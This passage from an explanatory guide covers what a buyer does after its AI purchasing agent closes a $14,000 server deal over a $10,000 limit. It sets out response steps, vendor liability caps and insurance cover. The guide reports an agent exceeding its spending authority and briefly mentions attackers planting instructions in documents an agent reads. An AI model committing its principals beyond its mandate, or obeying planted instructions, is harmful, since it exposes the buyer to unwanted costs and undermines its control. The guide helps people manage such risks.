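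4. Notify the supplier. A person should identify the order, say that the buyer disputes it, ask the supplier to hold the shipment, and reserve the buyer's rights. The notice need not reveal the limit. A late notice gives the supplier time to ship, may look like acceptance, and can miss a deadline in the framework agreement.
5. Look for similar open deals. The buyer should search its logs for every deal that closed after a change to the mandate without a new check. It should also withdraw any firm offers the agent has made, because a supplier could still accept them. If it waits until the server dispute is over, it may have missed the cancellation period on other orders.
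6. Choose whether to accept, cancel or renegotiate. Somebody with authority to spend $14,000 should decide and record the decision. The longer this takes, the more the supplier may spend on storage or lose in resale value.
7. Correct the cause. The buyer should make its program re-read the mandate before every acceptance, then test this by lowering the limit during a practice negotiation. If it restarts the agent before fixing the fault, it will find it harder to call the next overspend unexpected.

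The choice depends mainly on the servers' value to the buyer and the cost of cancelling. If the supplier can resell all eight for $12,500, cancelling costs about $1,500 plus expenses. If the buyer needed the servers anyway, paying $14,000 may be cheaper than cancelling and starting again.

Renegotiation can suit both companies. At $1,750 each, five servers cost $8,750, within the $10,000 limit. The supplier would lose about $560 by reselling the other three at the same discount, and the buyer could offer to cover that. People at both companies should sign a new agreement stating that it replaces the old order. Otherwise the supplier might claim that the buyer has ordered 13 servers.

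The buyer should also tell its insurer on Friday. Liability policies often require prompt notice and forbid the policyholder to admit fault or settle without the insurer's consent, so the buyer could lose its cover by making the supplier a generous offer.

### What the agent's vendor will pay

If a software fault caused the overspend, the buyer may want its vendor to pay. According to Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), vendors typically supply agents "as is", disclaim responsibility for their reliability, and exclude liability for lost profits and other indirect losses. They usually cap any remaining liability at the fees the customer has paid. Any promise to cover claims by outsiders is usually limited to intellectual property claims and doesn't extend to an incorrect order.

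Suppose the buyer pays $200 a month for its agent and the contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees, or $2,400. If the vendor were liable, the buyer could recover the full $1,500 cost of cancelling the servers. But if a faulty update led to 100 such orders, the buyer would lose $150,000 and could recover at most $2,400.

The buyer would also have to show that the vendor was at fault. If the vendor promised that its software would apply the current limit to every acceptance, it broke that promise, because the software checked the limit only at the start. But if the buyer's staff set up the link to the access system, the mistake may be theirs. The settings and versions recorded in the log should help to show which explanation is right.

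Clifford Chance warns that older contracts may give customers no right to see an agent's logs, suspend it in real time, or get the vendor's help with an investigation. A buyer without these rights could be unable to stop its agent or preserve the evidence on Friday morning. Customers with large or custom contracts may be able to negotiate these rights, along with higher caps and specific promises about the agent's behaviour. Customers of standard products often can't, so they have to rely on limiting what the agent can do.

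### What insurance covers

Insurers have often covered AI risks simply because their policies didn't mention them. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* describes how insurers are now narrowing this cover, sometimes through small changes to definitions that customers may notice only when they make a claim.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a definition that covers any trained system that can create content or responses, including text, which easily includes a language-model agent. The exclusions are optional (Jones Day, 2026), and in July it was still unclear how many insurers would use them (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing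 as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026).

These exclusions matter little for the server purchase, because they concern bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. An overspend is none of these, so general liability insurance probably would not have covered it even without the exclusions.

Cyber insurance is more likely to help if an attacker caused the deal, for example by planting an instruction in a document the agent read. It is less likely to help if the agent used an outdated limit, because nobody broke into anything.

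Errors and omissions insurance covers claims by others over a company's professional mistakes. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) explains that cover generally requires an alleged wrongful act by the company operating the agent. The supplier could allege that the buyer set up its agent carelessly, but if the supplier only seeks payment under the contract, the insurer may call the claim an ordinary business debt. Some policies exclude AI altogether. Insurance Journal describes an "absolute" AI exclusion from the insurer Berkley for errors and omissions, directors' and officers', and fiduciary policies.

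A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re insures against errors by AI models, with limits of up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Cowbell's new policy for small and medium-sized US businesses appears to be the closest match for unauthorised deals. It covers incidents in which an AI system exceeds its authority or acts without required approval, and the cover may include misdirected transactions, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. The policy is meant for situations outside standard cyber and general liability policies, according to *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026). It becomes available on 1 January 2027, so it has no claims history yet.

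Before buying such a policy, a company should ask what counts as a loss. If the server buyer keeps the servers, it owns equipment worth about $14,000, so an insurer could argue that the buyer has lost nothing. The $1,500 cost of cancelling would be easier to claim.

Good records may also make insurance easier to get. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI’s Hidden Ceiling?* predicts that cover and premiums will increasingly depend on permission controls, approval thresholds and audit trails. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* reports that insurers are starting to distinguish supervised systems from autonomous ones, and suggests that they ask whether a named person is accountable for each system.

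Even with the right policy, the buyer may have to pay for a small mistake itself. If its deductible is $5,000 per incident, it would recover nothing for one $1,500 cancellation. For 100 such cancellations caused by a faulty update, the insurer might pay $145,000 if the policy treated them as one incident, or nothing if it treated each order as a separate incident.
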